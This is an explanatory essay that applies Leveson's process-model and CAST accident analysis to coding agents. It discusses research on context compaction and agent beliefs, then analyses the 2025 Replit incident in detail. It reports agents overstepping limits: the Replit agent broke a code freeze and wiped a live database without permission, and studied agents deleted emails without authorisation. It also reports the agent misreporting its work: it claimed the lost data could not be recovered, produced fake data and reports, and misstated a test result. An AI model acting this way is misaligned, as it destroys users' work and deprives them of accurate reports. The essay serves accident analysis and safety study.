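# False beliefs held by users, coding agents and vendors before AI agent accidents

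## What is a process model, and how does a false one cause an accident?

A process model is a controller's picture of the system it controls. The term comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems within limits. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation, such as a driver, a thermostat or the management of an oil refinery. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents happen because the controller's picture no longer matches the system, so the controller takes a step that would be safe if the picture were accurate but does harm in the real system.

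Coding agents are a new kind of controller. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop, together with the software around it, called the harness. Programmers use these agents on real systems, and occasionally an agent destroys what it was working on, as happened to a database on the programming platform Replit in July 2025 and to the data of the firm PocketOS in April 2026. In such accidents, at least three parties act on some picture of the situation: the agent, its user, and the vendor that builds and sells it. "False belief" is shorthand for a picture that does not match the situation. Applying the term to an agent does not imply that it is conscious, and whether a language model can have a process model at all is a separate question.

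### The control loop

The process model of a household thermostat, as Leveson (2011) describes it in *Engineering a Safer World*, holds the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a few laws about how temperature changes. When the stored temperature is below the setpoint, the thermostat turns on the heating, which is its control action. As the room warms, a sensor sends back new readings. This feedback updates the stored temperature until it reaches the setpoint and the thermostat turns the heating off. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the stored temperature may rise to 24 degrees while the room is at 15, and the heating stays off all night. The thermostat, sensor and boiler all work as designed, but the stored temperature doesn't match the room's.

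In control theory, a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Leveson says every controller, human or automated, needs such a model, at every level of an organisation. A thermostat needs only two variables in its model, while air traffic control needs a very large model. A refinery manager needs to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment and whether they follow the rules. The head of the oil company needs less detail about each refinery and a wider view of them all.

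Large or small, the model must hold the same sorts of information. For a roll-on/roll-off ferry, which cars and lorries board through doors in the bow, they might run like this:

- the relationships that must hold in the system, which Leveson also calls the control laws: the ship goes to sea only with its bow doors shut;
- the current state: the doors are open or shut, the ship is moored or moving;
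- the ways the state can change: a crewman shuts the doors, and a ship that sails with them open takes in water.

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left its berth at Zeebrugge, Belgium, at 6.05 pm with 459 passengers and 80 crew. It capsized in shallow water at 6.28 pm, according to Commercial Motor's *Disaster at sea* (2012). The official summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, gives the death toll as 193. The ship had sailed with its inner and outer bow doors open. It had no watertight compartments to contain water that reached the vehicle deck, according to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin.

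Leveson writes that the captain thought the doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave. His process model was wrong about one thing, the current state of the doors, and his order would have been correct if they had been closed. Nothing suggests that he misunderstood the rule or what an open door does to a ferry at sea.

The rules Britain brought in after the disaster help show why that entry was wrong. According to BTW Media's summary, they include a duty to report positively that the doors are closed and an indicator on the bridge, so that a captain learns the state of the doors and need not assume it. *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, published by the marine insurer UK P&I Club, points to a second gap, which is that the company's management had heard of some earlier incidents but the captains of its other ferries had not.

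### How the picture goes wrong

A process model can be false from the start because a designer built in an error or a trainer taught one. The United States lost a Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar satellite on board because of a typing error in a load tape, the file the onboard computer used to work out its steering instructions. Leveson counts the tape as part of the software's process model. The people on the ground also had a false model of the testing. Each group thought another had tested the software with the actual tape, but nobody had.

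A process model is often false because feedback is missing or wrong. The crew of the American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 were searching for a navigation point that lay behind them, but the cockpit displays left out every point the aircraft had passed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on hazard analysis, describe how wrong feedback misled the software of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to cut the spacecraft's descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but they also produced spurious signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements left it out. To even out the load on the processor, the programmers had the software start reading the sensors early. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

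A controller can form a false process model even from good feedback if it processes that feedback incorrectly. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the unit that measured the rocket's motion sent an error message, and the steering software read it as flight data. The software then had a false record of the rocket's orientation and sent an unsafe command to the engine nozzles.

Delay can also make a process model false. A water utility can get a rough idea of contamination quickly by measuring the chlorine left in its water, or it can have samples analysed, which is more accurate but slower. The analysis describes the water when the sample was taken, and the water may have changed by the time the results arrive.

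Leveson thinks the most common mismatch between a process model and the real system is that the model leaves out a state the system can enter. No model is complete, and she asks only that it be complete enough for the controller to act on it without breaking a safety rule. Her principle for feedback is stricter: "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

A false picture does its damage through what the controller then does or omits. Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds:

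1. The controller gives an unsafe command. The captain of the *Herald* ordered the ship out.
2. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. Before a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014, the operators did not use the manual trip switches. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), explains that they took the alarms and the swings in pressure for a normal part of starting up.
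3. The controller gives a suitable command too early or too late. The Mars lander needed its engines off, 40 metres further down.
4. The controller stops too soon or goes on too long. Pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking the brake pedals, which did not happen in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to rest, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to.

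### STAMP

Leveson calls her accident model STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. The competing model is the chain of events, in which each failure causes the next. A 2019 slide of hers, from a presentation hosted by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, shows the *Herald* accident as such a chain, in which a deckhand oversleeps, the doors stay open, the bosun does not check them, the captain is in a hurry, and the ferry leaves and capsizes. Under that model, the natural remedy is to make sure the deckhand wakes up on time. According to The Maritime Executive, the official inquiry laid more of the blame on his supervisors and on a slovenly company.

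In STAMP, safety is a matter of control. A hierarchy of controllers, from machines and their operators up through managers to regulators, is meant to enforce safety constraints, such as never letting a ferry sail with its doors open. An accident means that the hierarchy failed to enforce a constraint, and investigators try to find out why. A broken part is one possible reason, but no part of the Mars lander broke before its engines stopped, and many accidents in systems run by software also happen without a broken part.

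Process models are one of STAMP's three basic concepts, along with the constraints and the hierarchy, but false process models do not explain every accident. A controller with an accurate model may follow a bad procedure. People may not follow a correct command, or the equipment may fail to carry it out. The assistant boatswain failed to close the doors because he was asleep, not because of a false belief about them.

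The advantage of this approach over older methods is less settled than its inventors' confidence suggests. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, their STAMP-based hazard-analysis technique has found everything the traditional techniques found, and more. But Leveson concedes that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the hazard and operability analysis common in the chemical industry, and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. In the study she rates highest, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions for a fertiliser plant and still missed a requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

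### The designer, the operator and the actual system

Controllers seldom form their process models alone. Leveson's diagram distinguishes the designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system. The designer forms a model before the system exists, so it describes ideal or average behavior. For example, a designer may assume that a valve closes in a certain time, while real valves' closing times vary around it. The actual system differs from the design as soon as someone builds it, and it keeps changing as parts wear and people modify it. Operators form their models partly from training and written procedures, which come from the designer's model and carry over its errors, and partly from experience with the system itself.

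Procedures always lag behind the system, so operators keep their models current by testing them. Leveson says they must occasionally cross the boundary of safe behaviour to learn where it now lies. Automation that takes operators out of the loop removes the chance to do this, and Leveson comments, roughly, that everyone is then surprised by what follows. The usual response is more automation, which makes the problem worse.

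Before the Moerdijk accident, designers held a belief that was no longer true. Tests had shown that the catalyst in the reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm it up. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators still believed a runaway reaction was impossible, although the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell installations.

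A safety analysis can become wrong when a product's users change, even if the product stays the same. The engineers who analysed the hazards of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office during programming. That assumption became false when doctors began to implant the devices in children.

Operators can also misjudge what the automation between them and the system will do. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software fired a live missile instead.

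### The control structure of a coding agent product

The same kind of diagram fits a coding agent. The system under control, at the bottom, consists of the user's code, files and databases, and the services that run on them. Software teams usually keep several copies of this system. Programmers make changes in development, test them in staging, and run the live system, with customers' real data, in production. Emptying a database table is routine in development but may be ruinous in production, and the command can look the same in both. So for anyone who acts on these systems, the most important part of the process model is often the belief about which copy a connection leads to.

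The agent is the next level up. It acts on files and databases by issuing commands through the harness, and its feedback is the text that comes back: file contents, command output, error messages and test results. It can affect or read anything that its available credentials and connections allow, whether or not anyone intended it to have that access.

The user controls the agent by setting the task, writing instructions, supplying credentials and, where the harness asks, approving or refusing commands. Much of the user's feedback is the agent's own account of its work, which the user can check against the changed code, the command log and the running application. Industrial operators are in a similar position now that they mostly supervise automation instead of running the plant by hand. Leveson attributes many of their errors to confusion about the current state of the system, and she expects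 AI in process control to make things worse.

The vendor is further removed from the data, but its decisions affect more of it because they apply to every customer. It chooses the language model and the tools, writes the agent's standing instructions, and sets which commands need permission. It also influences users through documentation, default settings and advertising. Its feedback comes from its own tests before release, and from usage records, complaints and accident reports afterwards.

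An infrastructure provider may host the customer's database that the agent works on. In some products, the vendor is also the host. The host controls what a credential permits, whether a deletion takes effect immediately, and how long backups are kept. It receives requests, and a valid credential shows that a request is permitted, but usually not whether a person or an agent sent it or what the sender understood it to mean.

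Coding agents can take all four kinds of unsafe control action. An agent can delete a production table that it believes is a development table, fail to make a backup, alter a table before copying it, or abandon a change halfway. Users and vendors can also take unsafe control actions, as when a user approves something they should have refused or a vendor leaves out a permission check. A further kind of danger arises when two of these controllers act on contradictory process models.

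### What a CAST analyst asks

CAST, or Causal Analysis based on STAMP, is Leveson's procedure for investigating an accident that has already happened. The analyst identifies the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, draws the control structure and sets out the events. Then the analyst works upward from the physical system, asking at each level why the level above allowed what went on below. The teaching slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* give the headings to fill in for each controller, which amount to these questions:

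- What was it responsible for in keeping the system safe?
- Which unsafe control actions did it take?
- What in its circumstances accounts for them?
- What was wrong in its process model?

According to Leveson's book, the analyst should also establish what information the controller had, what information it needed but lacked, and why its process model contained the false entry.

The slides present an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, of the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington. The crew believed they were on runway 22 but took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft. The table gives part of Nelson's findings for three of the controllers.

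| Controller | Unsafe control action | False belief | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 and took off from it | This was runway 22, and the airport chart showed the route correctly | Darkness; too little sleep; no word that the taxi route differed from the chart |
| Tower controller | Cleared the take-off while the aircraft stood at the wrong runway | The aircraft had reached runway 22 | One person covering both tower and radar; too little sleep |
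| Airport authority | Changed a taxiway with only minimum signage, and set up no channel for pilots to report problems | Pilots would speak up if they were confused | Full marks in the last three federal inspections |

The point of the method is to fill in the other rows, because the crew's belief looks careless without them. Leveson warns analysts against hindsight, the habit of judging a decision by facts learned only afterwards. Phrases such as "should have known" are the usual sign of it. She thinks these phrases are usually unfair, but her main objection is that they end the inquiry just when analysts might learn something. She tells analysts to assume that people mean well and to ask why the action made sense to them at the time. That assumption fits users and vendors' staff more easily than it fits a program.

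Leveson's best example is a chemical tank that overflowed and injured several workers. The investigators concluded that the evidence should have been enough to show the control room operator that the tank was filling, but Leveson points out that most of the evidence he had indicated it was not. He had commanded the valve closed, and his panel showed it closed, but the valve had no position sensor, so the panel registered only that the signal had been sent. The flow meter read zero, and a colleague who went to the tank saw no flow. An alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was out of order, and he did not know it. When a higher alarm did go off, he thought it was false, because that alarm went off falsely about once a month and had never signalled anything serious. Meanwhile, an important alarm in another part of the plant needed his attention.

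The investigators replied, in effect, that he could have called up the trend data. Leveson answers with a distinction from Sidney Dekker, a writer on human error, between data that are available and data that a person could actually observe, given the display and their other tasks. For example, a line naming the production database four hundred lines up in an agent's log is available to the user, but the user may not have been able to observe it. To find out why the user approved the next command, an analyst has to reconstruct what was on the screen.

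## In what sense does a coding agent have a process model?

A coding agent's picture of the system is spread across what the language model learned in training, the text the model is working from, notes and summaries that the harness keeps, and records on disk. A thermostat, by contrast, represents the room's temperature with a single number that an engineer can find by opening the device.

From other people's code and documentation, the model learned general expectations, for example that a command called "drop" removes a table, or that a database with "dev" in its name is probably for development. Training supplies much of an agent's information about how systems change, but almost none about the current state of this customer's system. For example, it can't supply which server the customer's connection leads to today.

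The agent depends on its context window for information about the current state. The context window is the text the model processes each time it produces its next step, and it holds the user's request, the standing instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing this text, describes it as the agent's working state. The model itself keeps nothing from one step to the next. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the model "stateless" and says the harness adds the memory and persistent state that long tasks need.

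Records on disk include the code, configuration files, logs and state files. Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and databases, keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. If that file is missing, Terraform plans its changes as though the resources did not exist. An agent that relies on the file inherits its errors.

Most coding agents carry little from one task to the next. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg et al., 2026) reports that none of the agents it surveyed, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, maintains a model of its environment between questions. Each agent uses its tools to rebuild what it needs. This lets it read the system's current state instead of an old record, but it can inspect only as much as its limits on turns and time allow. In one test, Claude Code reported that an Amazon cloud account had no bucket policies, the rules that control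 access to stored files. It had sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets, and 65 buckets in the account had a policy that granted read access to any identity. The paper's comparison serves a security company's own product, so that product's winning scores deserve some caution, but the sampling problem doesn't depend on them.

Even a careful agent gets incomplete feedback. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the system without producing any informative output. The agent's context then contains the command but no result, so the agent has to infer what changed.

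### What a summary loses

On a long task the text outgrows the context window. The harness then usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Programmers call this compaction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents lose when their context is summarized. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

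On the same tasks, the agents' scores hardly depended on how often the harness compacted the text. An agent that has forgotten its progress can reread its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between programmers and agents, which contained 269 instructions that the researchers extracted. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In Leveson's terms, compaction tends to damage the rules that the system must obey more than the current state, which the agent can look up.

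An agent can act differently when compaction drops a rule from its context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers restated it after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so an agent can also break a rule that is in its context.

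Across their wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions that the researchers had inserted. That figure is probably too low for commercial coding agents, because most of the summarising models were open-weight and the researchers had placed the instructions in long stretches of unrelated text, whereas the sessions with 81% retention came from Claude Code. Forgetting also does not explain all rule-breaking, since the agents that cheated in Salle and colleagues' runs had begun before the first compaction.

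### Beliefs as probabilities

Control theorists and AI researchers commonly use a partially observable Markov decision process to describe a controller that cannot see the whole system. The system is in one of several possible states. When the controller acts, the state may change, and the controller receives an observation that is only partial evidence of the new state. The controller's *belief state* is a probability for each possible state, given everything it has done and observed so far.

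After each action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in *s′* = P(*o* | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × old belief in *s*, divided by P(*o*)

The sum over every old state *s* predicts where the action has left the system. The first factor then raises or lowers each prediction according to how well it accounts for the observation. Dividing by P(*o*), the overall probability of the observation, makes the probabilities add up to one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains that a belief state of this kind is a sufficient statistic for optimal control. A controller that has it could discard its log and still choose equally well.

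Here is an invented example. An agent is 50% sure that the database it is connected to is production. It queries a table of recent orders and gets an empty result. A production database would return nothing with probability 0.01, because real customers keep ordering, and any other database would return nothing with probability 0.5. A query doesn't change the system, so only the second half of the update matters:

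P(production | empty) = (0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.005 ÷ 0.255 ≈ 0.02

The agent should now be about 98% sure that this is not production. But if the query is broken, perhaps because of a misspelt filter, it returns nothing from any database. The empty result is then equally probable in production and elsewhere, so the agent should still be only 50% sure. An agent can allow for this possibility. If it gives a 10% chance to the query being broken, an empty result has probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 in production and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 elsewhere.

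| What the agent assumes about the query | P(empty) if production | P(empty) if not | Belief in production afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% |
| It has a 10% chance of being broken | 0.109 | 0.55 | 17% |
| It is broken | 1 | 1 | 50% |

An agent that trusts a broken query ends up with a false belief even though it does the arithmetic correctly. The Mars Polar Lander's software went wrong in a similar way because it did not allow for spurious signals from the legs.

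A coding agent does not run this calculation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that today's agents lack the component that would do so, and that however much they reason over their growing text log, they cannot recover what Bayes' rule would give automatically. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), agents' notes also record conclusions as plain fact and drop the uncertainty. In the example, the agent would probably write "this is the test database". If the query later turned out to be broken, the note would not show that the conclusion had depended on that query.

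An explicit record of beliefs seems to help agents. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and Nare, 2026), language-model agents that could query a record of what was known and uncertain about the current state did better on tasks where they could see only part of that state.

### When a check pays

The same invented agent could settle the question before it deletes anything, say by looking up the server's address in the hosting company's console. Suppose this check takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours, and is never wrong, and that deleting a production database costs 1,000 hours of work. If the probability of production is *p*, deleting without a check costs 1,000 × *p* hours on average, so the check is worth making whenever

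1,000 × *p* > 0.05, or *p* > 0.00005

Being fairly sure is a good enough reason to edit a file but not to drop a database. Before dropping a database, a check is worthwhile if the chance of being wrong is above one in 20,000. For the agent that was 98% sure, that chance was about 390 times the threshold. Skipping the check saves three minutes but loses nearly 20 hours on average.

The threshold depends on how many production databases the check catches and how long a wrong action takes to undo. If the check catches only half of them, *p* must exceed 0.0001 for the check to be worth making. If it repeats the broken query, it catches none and is never worth making. A three-minute check also isn't worth making if a wrong action takes two minutes to undo. So an agent that wrongly believes it can restore the data in two minutes will skip the check, which is the right choice given that belief.

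An experiment in *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) supports focusing checks on the beliefs that matter most. Agents chose which beliefs to verify based on how critical each was to the task, how much depended on it, how old it was and how uncertain it was. In one simulated environment, these agents ended with correct beliefs about 43% of the state, compared with 31% for agents that checked at regular intervals. The checks also exposed errors that the agents' own reports of uncertainty had missed. But more checking did not necessarily raise task success, and 43% accuracy would be too low for a production database.

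### Does a language model have beliefs at all?

One objection is that a language model produces probable text. On this view, "this is the staging database" is just a probable sentence, and calling it a belief credits the program with a mind it may not have.

The functional reading of "belief" avoids that question. It requires only that something in the agent represents a state of the system and that the agent's behaviour depends on that representation. A researcher can test this by changing the representation, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues did roughly this. They used the same summaries and mailboxes in sessions with and without the restated instruction, and adding that one sentence cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

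A thermostat passes this test too, as critics can fairly point out, and control theorists have always accepted that a thermostat has a process model. This notion is so minimal that very little follows from it. It gives no reason to think that the agent understood what a deletion would mean to the customers, or that it deserves blame.

A more serious worry is that beliefs are too easy to ascribe. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classic theorems of decision theory can fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices without showing that it has learned anything about the world. This may even be possible for an agent that acts at random. The functional reading is therefore safest where there is an actual representation that can be identified and changed, such as a line in the context.

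Richens and colleagues took a different route and tried to prove that a capable agent must contain a model of its world. They considered an agent that sees the full state of its environment. It must achieve goals of up to *n* successive steps, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. They proved that the choices of such an agent are enough to recover *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error no larger than

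√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a faultless agent with *n* = 101 and *P* = 0.3, this comes to about 0.065. The proof offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose a command succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent must commit in advance to either at most *k* successes in 100 attempts or more than *k*. A competent agent chooses "more" when *k* is 10 and "at most" when *k* is 50. It switches when *k* is near 30, which reveals the probability it is acting on.

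The theorem has limits that matter for accidents. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no model. Even a good agent's model can omit rare outcomes, such as a routine command destroying data. The theorem concerns how the world changes, whereas *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a belief about which state the world is in and a way to update that belief. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses its model, or established anything deeper about what it knows.

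Their agent also sees the full state of its environment, which a coding agent does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and act partly at random. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the real state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Many programming tasks have goals of this kind, such as "make the error message go away".

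Nayebi proves that an agent whose average performance on prediction tasks is close to the best possible must have a memory that distinguishes histories calling for opposite confident predictions. Suppose an agent bets on the same yes-or-no question about two databases, and the answer is "yes" 90% of the time for one and "no" 90% of the time for the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it will win half its bets on average, 44% fewer than it could have. The proof covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so an agent never penalized in training for confusing production with staging need not have a memory that distinguishes them.

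*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the database case, although its demonstration uses a simulated grid. If two environments look the same at some point but need different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something different in its memory. Production and staging copies of a database often look the same at the moment of deletion, so the agent has to tell them apart using information from earlier in its history, which a summary may have dropped.

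All these theorems assume that an agent is competent and conclude that it has a model. An agent that has just deleted the wrong database was not competent on that occasion, so the theorems cannot show that it represented the two databases as distinct.

Other researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a fact from the model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes on models working as coding agents could decode the outcome of an edit many steps before the agent made it. It also cites Jin and Rinard (2024), who trained a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid and then recovered the programs' current and future states from its activations. These results are strong evidence that such models represent more than word order.

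The representations may not be reliable. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gave Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, a record of controlled interventions and tested whether a probe could read from the model's activations which intervention affected what, and after what delay. The probe scored 0.958 on the kind of case it had been trained on, 0.847 when the names changed and 0.583 when the delay changed. Guessing would score about 0.5. The activations contained the information, but in a form that the probe could not carry over to a slightly different system. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information it finds. After a real accident, the customer cannot examine a commercial model's activations, but may have the transcript and can run the agent again on a copy of the system with one line changed.

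## What did the agent, the user and the vendor believe before the Replit deletion?

Replit is a website where people build and publish software. Its AI agent writes code from plain-language descriptions, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using Replit to build an app around a database of business executives. The agent deleted the database and then wrongly told him that the records could not be recovered.

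Almost everything public about the case comes from Lemkin, who posted on X as he worked and attached screenshots of the agent's replies. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database. According to NDTV, he also promised a postmortem to find out exactly what had happened, so the company did not claim to know at that point. The agent's reasons are the least reliable part of the record, because they come from its answers to Lemkin's angry questions after the event. Its statement that it "panicked" is poor evidence of a cause, and a controlled rebuild of the incident can test the cause better.

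### The days before

Lemkin set himself 30 days to build a working app and began posting about it on 11 July, according to Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. By day four the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs, but Lemkin was still enjoying himself. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 12 July blog post describing how he built a prototype in a few hours and the thrill of clicking "Deploy" and seeing it go live. On day seven he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. It had charged him $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

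The user's mood then changed, and he complained that Replit had deceived him all day by hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports and misreporting the result of a unit test (an automatic check on one piece of code). He tried and failed to restore an earlier good version of the code, then declared a code freeze and went to bed, according to Jikguard's *Bad vibes*.

A code freeze is a period in which a team agrees not to change its program, often before a launch. Lemkin also had the rule in writing. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* describes a directive file that forbade further changes without explicit permission, and another rule that the agent must always show its proposed changes first.

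The scope of the freeze on the day of the deletion is unclear. In a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, Lemkin says he got up early that day, excited to continue although Replit kept ignoring his freezes, and that by the end of the day "we rewrote core pages and made them much better". A strict freeze would have ruled out those rewrites, so he may have lifted it in the morning, approved the changes one at a time, or declared a new freeze later.

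### The deletion

Lemkin published that post on 18 July under the heading "Day 9" and dated the deletion to the day before, 17 July. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates it to 18 July, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he discovered it on day nine. A deletion late in the evening would fit all three accounts.

The accounts differ more seriously on whether Lemkin was present when the agent deleted the database. One of his first posts threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it between his last session and the present one, so he seems to have come back and found it empty. The opening of a Fast Company interview with Masad, which the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reprints, gives the same order of events. But in a reply quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote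 that Lemkin said "No" and "Stop" immediately, when it was already too late. If he was present, the agent could have asked him before running the command and had an answer within a minute, but if he was away, obeying the rule meant stopping work until he returned.

According to the agent, it queried the database and received empty results. It then "panicked", assumed that `npm run db:push` would be safe, and ran it without asking.

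`npm run` starts whatever script the project has stored under the name that follows, so its effect depends on the project. In projects that use Drizzle, a common database library, `db:push` by convention changes the database's tables to match those described in the code. This can mean dropping a table and every row in it. Lemkin's script probably did something similar, because Console & PC Gaming reports that the agent dropped the production tables and left empty ones in their place. The command's name doesn't suggest deletion, and on an empty database it would have destroyed nothing.

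The agent put the loss at 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, gives the same figures. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, although the project was nine days old. Perhaps it meant the executive records, which SaaStr had curated for months, according to Jikguard's article. heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* describes the app as a demo that held real data, and puts Lemkin's loss at about 100 hours of work. The Stack considers "production" too grand a word for such a new project. But the records were real, and the agent had no separate copy of the database to test on.

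### The rollback that worked

Replit had a rollback function that returned a project to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that rollback did not cover databases, and that it had destroyed all the database versions anyway. Lemkin believed this for a time, and Analytics India Magazine reported the loss as irreversible. Then he tried the rollback and the data came back. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, still describes the loss as permanent, but Lemkin's post contradicts this.

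SaaStr's article says that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he later learned about AI. He went back to work on the app on 19 July and wrote the next day that there was no way to enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and that the agent had broken his latest freeze seconds after he posted this.

### The 4,000 invented people

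Many reports add that the agent made up a database of some 4,000 people, and the OECD summary says that it fabricated data to cover up the deletion. But Lemkin's posts suggest that the fake data came first. He complained about it before the database disappeared and accused the agent of using it to hide bugs. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* also describes him struggling to stop the agent from generating synthetic data before the deletion.

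The agent most likely invented the 4,000 records during the earlier trouble with fake data, not to hide the deletion, but this is uncertain because none of the posts that the press quoted dates them. Lemkin mentioned the records afterwards, in a LinkedIn video, and The Register lists them among the agent's other errors. SaaStr's article alleges that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but the only false statements it describes are about recovery. The agent also admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, and 4,000 fictional people would not have convincingly replaced 1,206 real ones.

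The agent may have added made-up people to Lemkin's database because it mistook the database for a development copy, though this is conjecture. Programmers routinely fill development databases with made-up people to test their programs.

Lemkin says he gave eleven instructions in capital letters, but it is also unclear what they were about. In the video, as quoted in The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025), he seems to be talking about the invented users, while SaaStr's article connects the warnings with the code freeze.

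### The false beliefs

The table records the beliefs roughly as a CAST analyst would. The agent's entries come from its own explanations, and Lemkin's come from his posts and SaaStr's article. Replit's entry is an inference from how the company built the product.

| Who held it | False belief | What was true | Feedback that could have corrected it | Action it led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The database was empty, so a push was safe | It held the executive and company records, unless an earlier step had already removed them | A different query, an earlier record count, or a question to Lemkin | Ran the command without permission |
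| Agent | Rollback could not restore the database | Rollback restored it | Replit's documentation, or an attempt at rollback | Told Lemkin that the records were gone for good |
| Lemkin | A freeze instruction would hold the agent back, at least from the live data | Nothing in Replit enforced it | The agent's earlier breaches of his freezes | Relied on the instruction while the agent could still change everything |
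| Lemkin | Development work and the live app used different databases | They shared one | The connection settings, or a test record that turned up in both places | Let the agent build and test against real records |
| Lemkin | The agent was right that the data were lost | The data were recoverable | Replit's quick-start guide, or an attempt at rollback | Did not attempt the rollback at first |
| Replit | One shared database was acceptable for the time being | Customers kept real records in it, and the agent could delete them | Customers' requests and complaints, or trials of the agent on an app with live data | Gave the agent write access to live data, with only its instructions to restrain it |

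### Why the agent's beliefs were easy to form

The agent's empty results may have come from a broken query, as in the invented example, with the records still in place until the push. Or an earlier command may have already removed the records, in which case the agent was right that the database was empty and the push did not cause the loss. Which of these happened is unknown. The agent blamed the push, but its only evidence was the text in its context and whatever it could look up.

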